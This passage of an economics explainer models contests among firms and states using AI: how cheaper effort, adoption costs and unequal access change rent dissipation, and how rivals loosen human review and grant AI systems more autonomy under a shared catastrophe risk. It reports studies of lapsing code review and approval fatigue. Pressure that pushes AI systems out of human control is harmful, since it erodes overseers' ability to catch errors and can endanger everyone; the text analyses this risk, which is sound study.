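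Economists call this the discouragement effect. The firm that is behind reduces its effort, and the leader can then reduce its own. The two firms spend 64 on average over the whole contest, including about 16 each in the first battle. That is more than the 50 they would spend on a single battle, but over a third of the prize is left.

Longer contests do not necessarily use up the rest. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* that two equal contestants keep some minimum share of the prize, however long the contest, if the rules count only how many battles each has won and ignore the order. This covers both a race to a set number of wins and a tug-of-war, in which a contestant must get a certain number of wins ahead. In both, an early win helps for the rest of the contest.

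Dissipation approaches 100 percent if leads don't last. This happens in a contest that requires a long run of consecutive wins, where a single loss erases the leader's progress, and in a tug-of-war where random events sometimes send both sides back to the start. Deng and colleagues identify the condition that each contestant will almost certainly be in a nearly hopeless position at some point before the contest ends. When one contestant first reaches that point, its position is worth almost nothing. The leader's position is also worth almost nothing, because it will almost certainly lose its lead and has to spend resources on the contest in the meantime.

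Deng and colleagues apply this to markets in which new technology repeatedly displaces the leader, as happened to Nokia in phones and Kodak in film. Among firms that delegate to AI systems, one that learns from every job it wins may pull further ahead, which discourages its rivals. But if a firm leads because it uses the newest model, the next release may end its lead, and that prospect can keep rivals spending for years.

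### When a leader's effort weakens its rival

A leading firm's effort can also change how much its rival's effort achieves. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* defines suppression as the case where more effort by the leader makes the rival's next unit of effort less effective, and empowerment as the case where it makes that unit more effective. Strong patents create suppression because they let a leader shut rivals out of a line of research. When knowledge leaks, the leader's research helps its rivals instead. Tullock's rule always implies suppression, so the paper uses a different contest success function that allows both.

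Dissipation is highest at a moderate degree of suppression. With one set of values from the paper and a prize of 100, two firms spend 12.5 each if neither effect is present, so D is 25 percent. As suppression grows, a lead becomes more valuable, and spending peaks at 25 each, which raises D to 50 percent. If suppression is twice as strong as at the peak, the firms can no longer settle on fixed amounts. In one equilibrium, each spends 25 half of the time and nothing otherwise, so average spending falls back to 12.5 each and D to 25 percent.

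An all-pay auction is the extreme case of suppression under Tullock's rule, and it produces full dissipation. The fall in spending past the peak therefore comes from the paper's function, which the paper does not analyze at that extreme. The fall still shows that making a contest harsher for whoever is behind need not raise spending.

### The Tullock paradox

Lobbying would be a far larger industry if political contests used up most of what they were worth. Marginal Revolution's *The Tullock paradox* (2006) repeats an estimate by economist Thomas Stratmann that $192,000 of contributions from the American sugar industry in 1985 decided a House vote. The vote delivered more than $5 billion in subsidies over five years, about 26,000 times the contributions. The $192,000 leaves out lobbyists' salaries and other spending, but these would have to be vast to close the gap.

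Contributions may buy very little. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002) found that most campaign money comes from individuals, and argue that people give mainly to take part in politics. They also found that only one in four earlier studies supported the idea that contributions buy legislators' votes. R for contributions would then be low. Marginal Revolution accepts this argument for big programmes such as social security, where voters have the main say, but finds it less convincing for the details of smaller policies. The prizes may also be smaller than they look. Cato Unbound's *Empirical Assumptions about Rents* (2013) concedes that political rents exist but argues that they are in line with what companies could earn on other investments.

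Unequal stakes can also explain partial dissipation, even when the highest spender always wins. Suppose an industry values a subsidy at 100, and the only organised opposition would pay at most 1 to stop it. In an all-pay auction, the two sides would spend about 0.5 in total. Taxpayers and sugar buyers may lose billions together, but each loses too little to organise, so the industry faces almost no competing spending.

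It is hard to tell these explanations apart using only spending figures, because a low R, a small prize and a weak opponent all lead to low spending. Still, the explanations rule out Posner's shortcut of inferring the waste directly from the size of the rent. In AI delegation too, a valuable prize leads to heavy spending only under some of the following conditions.

| Condition | Effect on D | Counterpart in AI delegation |
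|---|---|---|
| The highest effort always wins | 100 percent for equal contestants | The fastest system gets every job |
| R is above 2, with two equal contestants | 100 percent | A slightly better AI-written bid usually wins |
| Contestants can keep trying until satisfied | 100 percent | An agent generates designs until one clears a high bar |
| Anyone can enter | Close to 100 percent, counting entry costs | Every firm can rent the same AI system |
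| Entry is expensive and visible | Can be far below 100 percent | Bidders need a costly certified system, and rivals know who has one |
| One contestant is clearly stronger | Falls as the gap grows | One firm has a much better system or cheaper computing |
| Contestants don't know each other's values | Below 100 percent, though a small inequality can raise spending | Firms can only guess what a contract is worth to a rival |
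| Contestants dislike risk | Below 100 percent unless others replace them | One unchecked error could ruin a small firm |
| Early wins give a lasting lead | Below 100 percent, however long the contest | Each job supplies data that improves the winner's system |
| Leads keep disappearing | Approaches 100 percent in a long contest | Each new model release lets rivals catch up |
| The leader's effort weakens its rival's | Can rise and then fall | The leader ties up data or chips that its rival needs |

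## When AI makes effort cheaper for every contestant

The cost of a unit of effort, c, does not appear in the formula for D, so if AI halves c for every contestant, total spending under Tullock's rule stays the same. For example, when two firms compete for a prize of 100 with R = 1 and a unit of effort costs 1, each firm buys 25 units and spends 25. When a unit costs ½, each buys 50 units and still spends 25. In both cases, each firm wins half the time and nets 25 on average.

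If the firms had kept to 25 units, each would have saved 12.5. They lose all of that saving to the contest, even though D stays at 50 percent. Each contestant's expected profit doesn't depend on c either. So when costs fall for everyone, equal contestants lose the entire saving, whether they normally spend 5 percent of the prize or 95 percent.

If we measure each firm's effort in dollars instead of pages, the cost per page, c, drops out of the problem, because under Tullock's rule each firm's chance of winning depends only on the ratios between efforts. The same argument applies to an all-pay auction, where the firm that spends the most still makes the highest effort. It also applies when contestants have different costs, provided AI cuts everyone's cost by the same percentage.

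*AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) makes a similar argument about American litigation. The outcome of a lawsuit often depends on which side has better lawyers, so if both sides become more productive, each needs more and better work to get the same result. The paper cites the precedent of discovery, when the parties hand over relevant documents. Digital search could have made discovery cheap, but average litigation costs per Fortune 200 company rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, counting only cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees.

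Under Tullock's rule, spending would have stayed flat, so something else must explain the rise. The stakes may have grown. Discovery also lets each side raise the other's costs, which the model leaves out. A broad request forces the opponent to review more documents, and the side with higher costs tends to settle on worse terms. Curl and colleagues concede that the evidence is too limited to show what digitisation caused.

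### When a general cost cut changes total spending

AI can change how much contestants spend if their chances of winning depend on more than the ratio between their efforts. Under Hirshleifer's rule, those chances depend on the difference between efforts. In the earlier example of this rule, two contestants spent nothing because the first dollar of effort was worth exactly $1. If AI doubles the effort a dollar buys, the first dollar is worth $2, and spending nothing is no longer an equilibrium.

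*Success functions in large contests* (2024) gives another case, in which luck affects the result, a fixed share of contestants win, and the cost of effort rises with its square. Halving the cost of every level of effort then doubles D. The paper's formula can give a D above 100 percent, but it can't describe an equilibrium there because contestants would do better by making no effort.

AI may also change how quickly costs rise with effort. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) considers Tullock's rule with R = 1 and a cost of effort proportional to x raised to the power γ. The dissipation rate is then

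D = (n − 1) ÷ (γn)

Suppose two firms each write bids with a small staff, and overtime makes each additional page more expensive than the last, so that γ = 2. D is 25 percent, and each firm earns 37.5 percent of the prize. If both switch to an AI system and can run any number of copies at the same price per copy, γ falls to 1. D then rises to 50 percent, and each firm's earnings fall to 25 percent of the prize, because rising overtime costs no longer limit how much the firms spend on bids.

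### Whether to adopt

So far every contestant has received the AI for free. Suppose instead that two firms each decide whether to pay a fixed cost, F, for AI that halves their cost per unit of effort, c. They decide at the same time, see each other's decision, and then choose their efforts, with V = 100 and R = 1.

If only one firm adopts, it pays ½ for a unit of effort and its rival pays 1. Corchón's solution for unequal costs gives the adopter a two-thirds chance of winning. He also shows that two rivals who value the prize equally spend the same amount of money on effort even when their unit costs differ. Here each spends 22.2, which buys the adopter twice as much effort. The adopter earns 66.7 − 22.2 = 44.4 before its adoption cost, and the other firm earns 33.3 − 22.2 = 11.1. A firm's profit is therefore:

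| | Rival does not adopt | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Firm does not adopt | 25 | 11.1 |
| Firm adopts | 44.4 − F | 25 − F |

With F = 10, a firm that adopts earns 34.4 instead of 25 if its rival doesn't adopt, and 15 instead of 11.1 if the rival does. Both firms therefore adopt and earn 15 each. Together they spend 50 on effort and 20 on adoption, so D rises from 50 to 70 percent.

The thresholds follow from the same table. The first firm to adopt gains 44.4 − 25 = 19.4 before paying F, and the second gains 25 − 11.1 = 13.9. Both adopt if F is below 13.9, only one adopts if F is between 13.9 and 19.4, and neither adopts if F is above 19.4.

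| F | Firms that adopt | Profits | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Both | 20 each | 60 percent |
| 10 | Both | 15 each | 70 percent |
| 13 | Both | 12 each | 76 percent |
| 16 | One | 28.4 and 11.1 | 60 percent |
| 20 | Neither | 25 each | 50 percent |

The firms do worst when adoption is expensive but still just worth it for both. At F = 13, both buy the AI to avoid falling behind, although each would save only 12.5 even if both firms kept their effort at the old level.

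*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) models the academic job market similarly. A professor who adopts AI can raise a research assistant's visible output and chance of admission to a doctoral programme. But each strong application makes the others worth less, and the participants compete away the gains.

Some data are consistent with AI giving an advantage to the applicants who use it. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) examines grant proposals from two large American universities. At the National Institutes of Health, proposals with high AI involvement were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than those with low involvement. The comparison accounts for lasting differences between researchers, but it doesn't prove that AI caused the advantage, and proposals to the National Science Foundation showed no significant link between AI involvement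 and funding. Even if AI did cause the advantage, applicants could not all gain those 4 points from a fixed budget.

### Better AI raises what firms will pay for it

Suppose AI multiplies the effort that a unit of money buys by k, so the example above has k = 2. A lone adopter then wins with probability k/(1 + k) and earns Vk²/(1 + k)² before paying F. Its rival earns V/(1 + k)². If both adopt, each earns V/4 − F, so the second firm adopts as long as

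F < V/4 − V/(1 + k)²

The first firm's threshold is always higher, so this condition decides whether both adopt. For V = 100:

| k | Both adopt if F is below | Profit left to each firm at that F | D at that F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.9 | 11.1 | 78 percent |
| 5 | 22.2 | 2.8 | 94 percent |
| 10 | 24.2 | 0.8 | 98 percent |

Without AI, each firm keeps 25. When k is large, a firm that doesn't adopt AI keeps almost nothing if its rival does, so it will pay nearly all of that 25 to adopt AI too. D can therefore approach 100 percent even with R at 1 and only two firms, but only if F is close to the threshold. If powerful AI costs almost nothing to adopt, D stays near 50 percent.

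Much depends on who sets F. With k = 2, a monopoly provider could charge each firm just under 13.9 and collect 27.8. It could earn more by auctioning an exclusive licence. The winning firm would earn 44.4 before paying for the licence and the other firm would earn 11.1, so each would bid up to the difference, 33.3. Either way, both firms keep about 11.1 and D is 78 percent, although part of their spending is a transfer to the provider. Competition between providers would push F down towards the providers' costs.

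Adding a third firm also raises D. With k = 2 and F = 10, all three firms adopt, spending 66.7 on effort and 30 on adoption in total, so D is 97 percent. A firm that refused would have no chance of winning, because its best response to two rivals with half its unit cost is to make no effort. Cornes and Hartley prove more generally, for R = 1, that enough contestants with a better technology drive out everyone else. If AI buys 10 percent more effort per dollar, eleven adopters are enough to drive out the non-adopters.

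A fourth firm would stay out because it would earn only 6.25 in a four-way contest, less than the adoption cost. More competition can therefore either encourage or discourage investment. *Contest with pre-contest investment* (Fu and Lu, 2009) likewise finds that investment before a noisy contest does not steadily rise or fall as the number of contestants grows.

### When the highest effort always wins

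The pressure on both firms to adopt depends on the contest being noisy. In an all-pay auction, a firm earns nothing on average unless its costs are lower than its rival's. Once one firm has adopted, if the other adopted too, it would pay F and still earn nothing.

*Contests with Investment* (Münster 2006) models two identical contestants who can pay to lower their costs before an all-pay auction. Its result applies to the two carriers whose AI systems race to accept haulage jobs. Suppose the prize is 100, adopting AI costs F = 10, and AI halves the cost of effort, c. One carrier adopts AI and expects to gain 40 after paying F, while the other expects to gain nothing. D, the share of the prize used up, is 60 percent, compared with 100 percent without AI. The option to adopt leaves the carriers better off in total because it makes their costs of effort unequal.

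But each carrier would rather be the one that adopts. Münster also finds an equilibrium in which neither can count on the other to hold back, so both decide at random. In the example, each adopts with 80 percent probability. When both adopt, which happens 64 percent of the time, their spending averages 120. Over all cases, D is back at 100 percent. Dissipation is also full if the investments are secret, since a carrier can't discourage its rival with an advantage that the rival doesn't know about. If one carrier invests first and in public, it spends enough to deter the other from following.

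Clark, Kundu and Nilssen (2025), in *Investment and endogenous efficiency in a contest*, extend the analysis to contestants who value the prize differently. Again, at most one invests, and it may be the one who values the prize less, who then becomes the favourite. In *Endogenous technology choice in contests* (2026), players choose between an old technology and a new one whose return is uncertain but the same on average, and here too only some switch.

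### Unequal access

One firm may have AI that its rival can't buy. If that firm gets k times as much effort per dollar as its rival, leaving aside the AI's purchase price, two firms with R = 1 have a dissipation rate of 2k/(1 + k)². That is 44 percent for k = 2 and 17 percent for k = 10. At k = 10, most of the gain from AI survives, but nearly all of it goes to the leader, which earns 83 of the 100 while its rival earns less than 1.

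Cornes and Hartley show that with R = 1 and m active contestants, D can't exceed (m − 1)/m, and it reaches that limit only if the contestants are identical. AI that helps weaker firms catch up therefore raises dissipation. If one firm pays 1 per unit of effort and its rival pays 2, they earn 44.4 and 11.1. If AI lowers both costs to ½, each earns 25. The weaker firm gains, but their combined profit falls from 55.6 to 50.

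Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) describe how such levelling might happen in *Performance Manipulation*. Their contestants divide their effort between routine work, which AI makes more productive for everyone, and creative work, which yields more for abler people. Once AI is strong enough, everyone relies on routine work, and good results take abler people as much effort as they take anyone else. The results can then no longer be used to tell who is abler. If such a contest followed Tullock's rule, the contestants would put in effort as equally matched rivals do.

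Qiu and colleagues also analysed nearly 1,500 scripts from competitions on Kaggle, a machine-learning site. More able contestants used more creative techniques than the others but about the same number of routine ones. These results support the distinction between creative and routine effort, but they don't show how strong AI affects a contest, because the competitions took place before ChatGPT's release.

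Levelling can also bring in new contestants. Suppose two established firms pay 1 for a unit of effort, and an outsider stays out because it would have to pay 2. If AI cuts the cost to ½ for all three, the outsider joins, D rises from 50 to 67 percent, and each established firm's profit falls from 25 to 11.1, even if the AI is free.

Reducing the cost of effort, c, equally for everyone wouldn't by itself attract newcomers, because the profit from competing doesn't depend on c. A fall in the fixed cost of taking part would attract them. In Corchón's model of entry, that fixed cost is what contestants could have earned elsewhere. The surge in responses that Wilkinson reports may reflect a lower fixed cost, because a chatbot removes most of the work of preparing any response at all.

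### When effort has an upper limit

Firms keep the gain from cheaper effort if they can't increase their effort in response. Suppose the road authority reads no more than 25 pages of each bid, and each page is a unit of effort. When a page costs 1, two firms with R = 1 would write 25 pages even without the limit. If AI halves the cost, they would like to write 50 but still submit 25. Each spends 12.5 instead of 25 and earns 37.5, and D falls to 25 percent.

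The limit also corrects the decision to adopt. A firm that adopts can't use the cheaper pages to get ahead of its rival, so it gains only the 12.5 it saves, and its rival loses nothing. Both firms adopt if F is below 12.5. With F = 10, each ends up with 27.5, compared with 15 when effort has no limit.

A page limit works this way only if firms win by writing longer bids. If the firms can have an AI system rewrite the same 25 pages a thousand times, the page limit doesn't cap the effort that goes into their bids.

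The time readers have may also limit contestants' effort, though not always firmly. Curl and colleagues expect judges who face a large volume of AI-assisted legal work to take longer over cases or delegate more to assistants. Readers can use AI too. Wilkinson cites a request for proposals in which the Defense Department warned that it might use AI to help analyse the bids, although officials would make the final decisions. Bidders may find it worthwhile to write more if AI increases how much the department can read.

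### Savings outside the contest

AI can also save money on work that has no effect on who wins. Suppose the road firms' system also handles their payroll and saves each firm S, whether or not it wins the tender. With F = 10, both firms adopt the system and each earns 15 + S. The contest uses up none of S, so both are better off than before AI if S is above 10.

A saving that only the winner receives is less secure. If the system makes the road repairs themselves cheaper, and the authority doesn't lower the contract price, the prize grows by the amount saved. The firms then spend half of that increase trying to win the contract. The saving on repairs would have to exceed 40 for each firm to earn more than the 25 it earned without AI.

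*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) models law firms that adopt AI both to win clients from one another and to lower the cost of their existing work. Winning clients from another firm is no gain to the industry as a whole, but lowering costs is. The model limits the savings to work where the firm is allowed to use AI, so a firm with many restricted matters saves less.

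Some legal work, such as estate planning, involves no opponent. AI may also reduce the cost of running a law office. Curl and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which lawyers spent only 2.3 hours of an eight-hour day on billable work and the rest on administration, collecting payments and finding clients. AI could save a firm money on the first two whatever its rivals do, but finding clients is a contest between law firms.

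## Less human review as a bid

A firm that lets its AI system submit bids nobody has read spends nothing extra when it submits them. Any loss comes later, and only if an error gets through. Whether skipping review works like spending money depends on who bears that loss.

### When errors fall on the contestant alone

Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100 with R = 1, and effort, x, is now the autonomy that each firm gives its AI system. Each unit of autonomy adds 1 to the firm's own expected loss from errors. Firm 1 then expects to make

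V·p₁ − x₁

This is what it would make if it bought effort at 1 per unit. Each firm therefore accepts an expected loss of 25 and keeps 25, so D is 50 percent.

Other results about money also apply here. If a better system makes half as many errors at every level of autonomy, each firm gives it twice as much autonomy and still expects to lose 25. If expected losses rise with the square of autonomy, each firm accepts an expected loss of only 12.5, like the firms whose overtime costs limited their bids.

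Expected losses are harder to see than spending, though. An expected loss of 25 may be a 1 percent chance of losing 2,500. In 99 contests out of 100, the firm's accounts would show no loss, and an outsider who counted only spending would put D at zero.

The firm may also be unable to pay 2,500, and then its customers or creditors bear part of the loss. Suppose each firm bears only half of the losses its errors cause. Autonomy then costs the firm ½ per unit, so it chooses 50 units instead of 25. Its own expected loss is still 25 and D is still 50 percent, but outsiders now also bear an expected loss of 25 from each firm. The two firms together cause expected losses of 100, equal to the prize.

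### When everyone bears the loss

Sometimes a contestant's error also harms its rivals. For example, if one road firm's AI system makes a bad enough mistake, the authority might ban all AI-written bids. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models contests with shared hazards of this kind, including human extinction.

In Polborn's model, x measures how much a player lets its AI system do independently. More autonomy makes the system stronger in the contest, which follows Tullock's rule. But if any player's autonomy reaches a critical level, which nobody knows in advance, a catastrophe hits all the players. F(x) is the probability that the critical level is no higher than x. The chance of a catastrophe depends only on x_max, the highest level of autonomy among the players.

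Polborn sets each player's loss from a catastrophe at 1 and measures the prize against it. A prize of V = 0.1 is worth a tenth of that loss. Player 1 expects

[1 − F(x_max)]·V·p₁ − F(x_max)

The first term is the player's expected winnings if there is no catastrophe, and the second is its expected loss from one.

A player that is more restrained than a rival can loosen its controls until it matches the rival without adding any risk, and its chance of winning improves. In equilibrium, then, all players choose the same autonomy. The remaining question is whether any of them wants to go further. At a common level x, nobody gains from a small further loosening if

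[1 − F(x)]·R·V·(n − 1) ÷ (n²·x) ≤ F′(x)·(1 + V/n)

The left side is the value of the extra chance of winning. On the right, F′(x) is the added probability of a catastrophe per unit of autonomy, and 1 + V/n is what a player would lose in a catastrophe, including its expected share of the prize.

When players value winning differently, the condition is hardest to meet for the player who values it most, so that player alone determines how much restraint is possible. For example, if one of two players values winning at 0.1 and the other at 0.01, they take the same risk as two players who both value it at 0.1. In a contest for money, a difference like this would reduce total spending.

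### A prize worth a tenth of the loss

Polborn works through an example in which the chance of a catastrophe rises in proportion to autonomy. If P is that chance, the condition above holds with equality when

P ÷ (1 − P) = [R·V·(n − 1)/n²] ÷ (1 + V/n)

The term in square brackets is what each player would spend in an ordinary contest for money. The odds of a catastrophe therefore equal that amount divided by what a player stands to lose. With two players, V = 0.1, and R = 3, the odds are 0.075 ÷ 1.05, or about 0.071, so P is about 6.7 percent.

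If neither player took any risk, each would expect 0.05, half of the prize. In equilibrium, each expects

0.933 × 0.05 − 0.067 = −0.02

Each player is 0.07 worse off than under full restraint, so together they lose 0.14 competing for a prize of 0.1. D is 140 percent if it includes their expected losses from a catastrophe.

| R | Probability of catastrophe | Each player expects | D |
|---|---|---|---|
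| 1 | 2.3 percent | 0.026 | 49 percent |
| 3 | 6.7 percent | −0.02 | 140 percent |
| 30 | 41.7 percent | −0.39 | 875 percent |

With R = 1, the players lose about as much as they would if they bid money. At higher values of R, the losses keep growing, whereas spending in a money contest would level off. For two players in this example, D equals R/2 times the probability of no catastrophe. Tullock's figure of 150 percent for R = 3, which was wrong for money bids, is nearly right here.

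Greater decisiveness generally leads to less restraint, and if R is high enough, the players give up restraint altogether. In the example, if complete autonomy carried a 30 percent risk, both players would allow it whenever R is above 18, even though the prize is worth only a tenth of the loss. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) use a different model, in which states race to field a dangerous military technology, and also find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

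At least one government has told its staff to favour speed. In a January memorandum, the US Department of War (2026) ordered them to accept that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (AI systems not quite doing what people intend). It also ordered them to remove obstacles to fast deployment, including any in testing and certification. In Polborn's model, that judgment can be correct for each side separately, but both can still end up worse off because each one's rival loosens its controls too.

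### Why players accept an expected loss

The proof that average spending can't exceed the prize assumes that a contestant can spend nothing and lose nothing. A shared hazard removes that option. In the example with R = 3, a player that gave its system no autonomy would still face the 6.7 percent risk its rival creates, and would have no chance of winning. Its expected payoff would be −0.067, worse than the −0.02 it gets by competing.

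A promise by both players to give their systems no autonomy would also not hold without enforcement, because either player could then take the whole prize by granting its system a tiny amount, at almost no risk.

The 6.7 percent risk is also the best case. If one player allows more autonomy than that, the other does best to match it, because tightening alone would weaken its system without making anyone safer. Every level of risk from 6.7 percent up to the maximum is therefore an equilibrium, including complete autonomy for both. Polborn follows Hirshleifer in expecting players to settle on the safest one, and notes that they would reach it if they moved one after the other. But two rivals that have already drifted to a 20 percent risk could stay there unless they tightened their controls together.

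States in Robert Powell's model of nuclear brinkmanship face a similar trade-off, because bringing more military power to a crisis also raises the risk to both sides. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) shows that more power for the stronger side can instead reduce this shared risk. Nuclear accidents become more likely the longer a conventional war lasts, and a one-sided war ends sooner.

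### Why two rivals take the greatest risk

Polborn finds that when a catastrophe would harm every player, each player loosens its controls less as the number of players grows. A slight advantage is less likely to beat a large field than a single rival, so each player gains less by loosening its controls, while its own loss from a catastrophe doesn't shrink when others share it. With pollution, by contrast, more polluters usually mean more pollution from each, because each suffers a smaller part of the harm it causes.

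For V = 0.1 and R = 3, the safest equilibrium is:

| Players | Probability of catastrophe | Each player expects | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7 percent | −0.020 | about 140 percent |
| 3 | 6.1 percent | −0.029 | about 190 percent |
| 5 | 4.7 percent | −0.028 | about 240 percent |
| 10 | 3.4 percent | −0.025 | about 350 percent |

Polborn's formula gives lower figures for the larger contests, 4.5 percent for five players and 2.6 percent for ten, but these aren't equilibria. The formula only rules out gains from small changes in autonomy. At those levels a player would gain from a large change, such as raising autonomy by a third in the five-player contest.

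The probability of catastrophe is highest with two players, but D rises with the number of players because a catastrophe then harms more of them. If the extra players would have been harmed anyway as bystanders, their losses aren't new, and the lower probability that comes with more players is an improvement.

The result also requires that no player values winning the prize more than avoiding the catastrophe. Polborn considers this a mild assumption. A player that valued them equally would accept a coin toss between winning and catastrophe instead of losing the contest with no catastrophe, and few people would do that if the catastrophe were extinction. A ban on AI-written bids is a much smaller loss, so a firm could value the prize more than avoiding the ban. If it valued the prize twice as much, and R = 1, the risk of a ban would be 20 percent with two such firms and 21 percent with three.

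### One threshold or many separate risks

Polborn's main historical example is the fear, in 1942, that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. The physics was the same for the American and German programmes, so a bomb size that was safe for one was safe for the other, and the risk depended only on the largest bomb. A single threshold might also suit AI if the question is whether a certain kind of autonomy is safe for anyone to allow.

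It suits independent mistakes less well. If each player's system could cause a disaster by itself, a second system would add risk even if it had no more autonomy than the first. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) assumes this in its base case, where everyone is safe only if every player avoids a disaster.

If the risks are separate in Polborn's example with two players and R = 1, each player again accepts a 2.3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, but together they now face a 4.6 percent risk instead of 2.3. Each player takes on a loss worth about a quarter of the prize and imposes an equal loss on its rival, which raises D from 49 to 97 percent. At R = 1.5, D is already 142 percent, so separate risks can lead to over-dissipation even when the contest isn't very decisive.

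Two of Polborn's other results also change. A player with less to gain now has a reason to hold back, because its caution makes everyone safer. And with R = 1, a third player raises the total risk from 4.6 to 6.2 percent, so two is no longer the worst number of players. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds up hazards across AI developers and finds that each races harder when it has more rivals, at least if the industry's total hazard at a given pace stays the same. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that firms race once there are more than a certain number of them, even though success has a negative expected value.

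Jensen and colleagues also consider disasters that only the winner can cause. This case would fit a contract for running a power grid, where the losers' systems never control it.

A shared hazard can lead to over-dissipation, but whether it does depends partly on how the risk rises with autonomy. If the chance of a catastrophe rises with the square of autonomy instead of in proportion to it, two players with R = 3 and a single threshold accept a risk of 3.4 percent, and D is 72 percent.

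### When loosening control costs or saves money

In Polborn's model, players can loosen their controls without investing anything. If autonomy also requires investment, he expects most of his results to hold, but a very decisive contest no longer has to end in complete autonomy. Players who value winning much less than the others may also stay below the common level of autonomy.

However, cutting review usually saves money on reviewers. Suppose that in the contest with private risk, each unit of autonomy adds 1 to a firm's expected losses but saves 0.2 in reviewers' pay. A unit then costs the firm 0.8, so it chooses 31.25 units instead of 25. Its expected losses rise by 6.25, which equals its total saving on reviewers' pay, so D is still 50 percent.

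### Does review slow a contestant down?

The whole argument assumes that control weakens a contestant. Some of the best evidence on this comes from software development, because companies record who reviewed each code change.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling the number of code changes per engineer. The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received written comments from a human fell from 39 to 21 percent. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to approval than comparable changes by the same people.

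This case shows that human review can delay work, and that a company under pressure to produce more may let review lapse. It isn't direct evidence about rivalry, because the company was trying to meet its own target. The looser review did no obvious harm, as the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, but this measure misses many defects.

Handing the review to AI may not remove the trade-off. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that those who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up.

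Human review can also take time without making anything safer. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve many steps in a row stop paying attention to what they approve. They also argue that long use of AI weakens the skills reviewers need. A firm that dropped such reviews would work faster and take little extra risk. In the model, x should therefore measure how much control people actually exercise, which may differ greatly from the number of approvals they give.

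Users can also approve fewer steps while keeping some control. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes Anthropic's study of people using its coding agent. Experienced users more often let the agent proceed without approving each step, but they also interrupted it more often when something looked wrong.

Review doesn't always decline. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of software projects that accepted every AI-written change without review fell steadily over the period studied. Among projects that skipped some reviews, 69 percent of AI-written tests were accepted without review, compared with 25 percent of bug fixes. The paper suggests that developers save their attention for the changes they consider risky. This would let a contestant gain much of the speed while taking on less risk.

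### When review helps a contestant win

Competition can favour human review if a person improves the AI system's work. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. But in the experiments that also tested AI alone, the combination did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. A contestant whose system already outperforms its staff may therefore compete less effectively if it involves them. The combination did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though the experiments weren't designed to show whether dividing the work caused the difference.

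Human involvement seems to help more on long tasks with many steps. For *Atria Dawn* (2026), people recalled the most serious difficulty in each task they had given an AI agent. In 76 percent of 588 cases, human intervention got the work moving again, and in 23 percent the agent recovered by itself. People mostly gave the agent information it lacked and seldom took over the work. In *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026), 20 experts who could use agents as assistants clearly outperformed agents working alone on office tasks, at every level of difficulty. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites three other systems that performed better with a person involved. This advantage may shrink as agents learn to recover from their own mistakes.

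Polborn's results assume that more autonomy always makes a player stronger. Suppose instead that a system performs best at a level of autonomy that carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, and worse with any more. The two players with R = 3 would then accept a risk of at most 2 percent, instead of 6.7 percent. Raising R wouldn't push them past 2 percent, because loosening their controls further would weaken them. The equilibrium with complete autonomy would also disappear, because a player could become stronger by tightening its controls, whatever its rival did.

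Jensen and colleagues describe this case as having a low or negative "safety tax", the performance a developer gives up to make a system safe. Their example is the self-driving car, which customers are unlikely to buy unless it is both capable and safe.

Whoever awards the prize can affect whether review helps a contestant win. In the example of the two road firms, a barely checked bid beat a checked one 70 percent of the time. If the authority excluded 40 percent of barely checked bids after finding false statements in them, such a bid would win only 42 percent of the time. Both firms would then check every page, even with no penalty beyond exclusion from that tender.

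## Models of firms and states racing with a shared hazard

Polborn's players already have an AI system and decide how much it may do on its own. In most other models of contests with a shared hazard, the players are companies or states that build AI, and they choose how fast to build it and how much care to take. Only some of these models' assumptions apply to firms that use AI without building it.

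In both cases, a contestant can gain on its rivals by taking less care, while bearing only part of the resulting harm. The models of developers often also assume that the first to finish takes most of the prize. This fits the carriers racing to accept haulage jobs but not the road tender, where an early bid has no advantage. The models also tend to assume that staying out of the race offers no protection. That is reasonable for a catastrophe that would harm everyone, but a haulier that doesn't use AI would lose little, and might even gain, if regulators banned AI dispatching. Only the last of these assumptions lets dissipation exceed 100 percent, so results that depend on it apply to few adopters.

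### The first models

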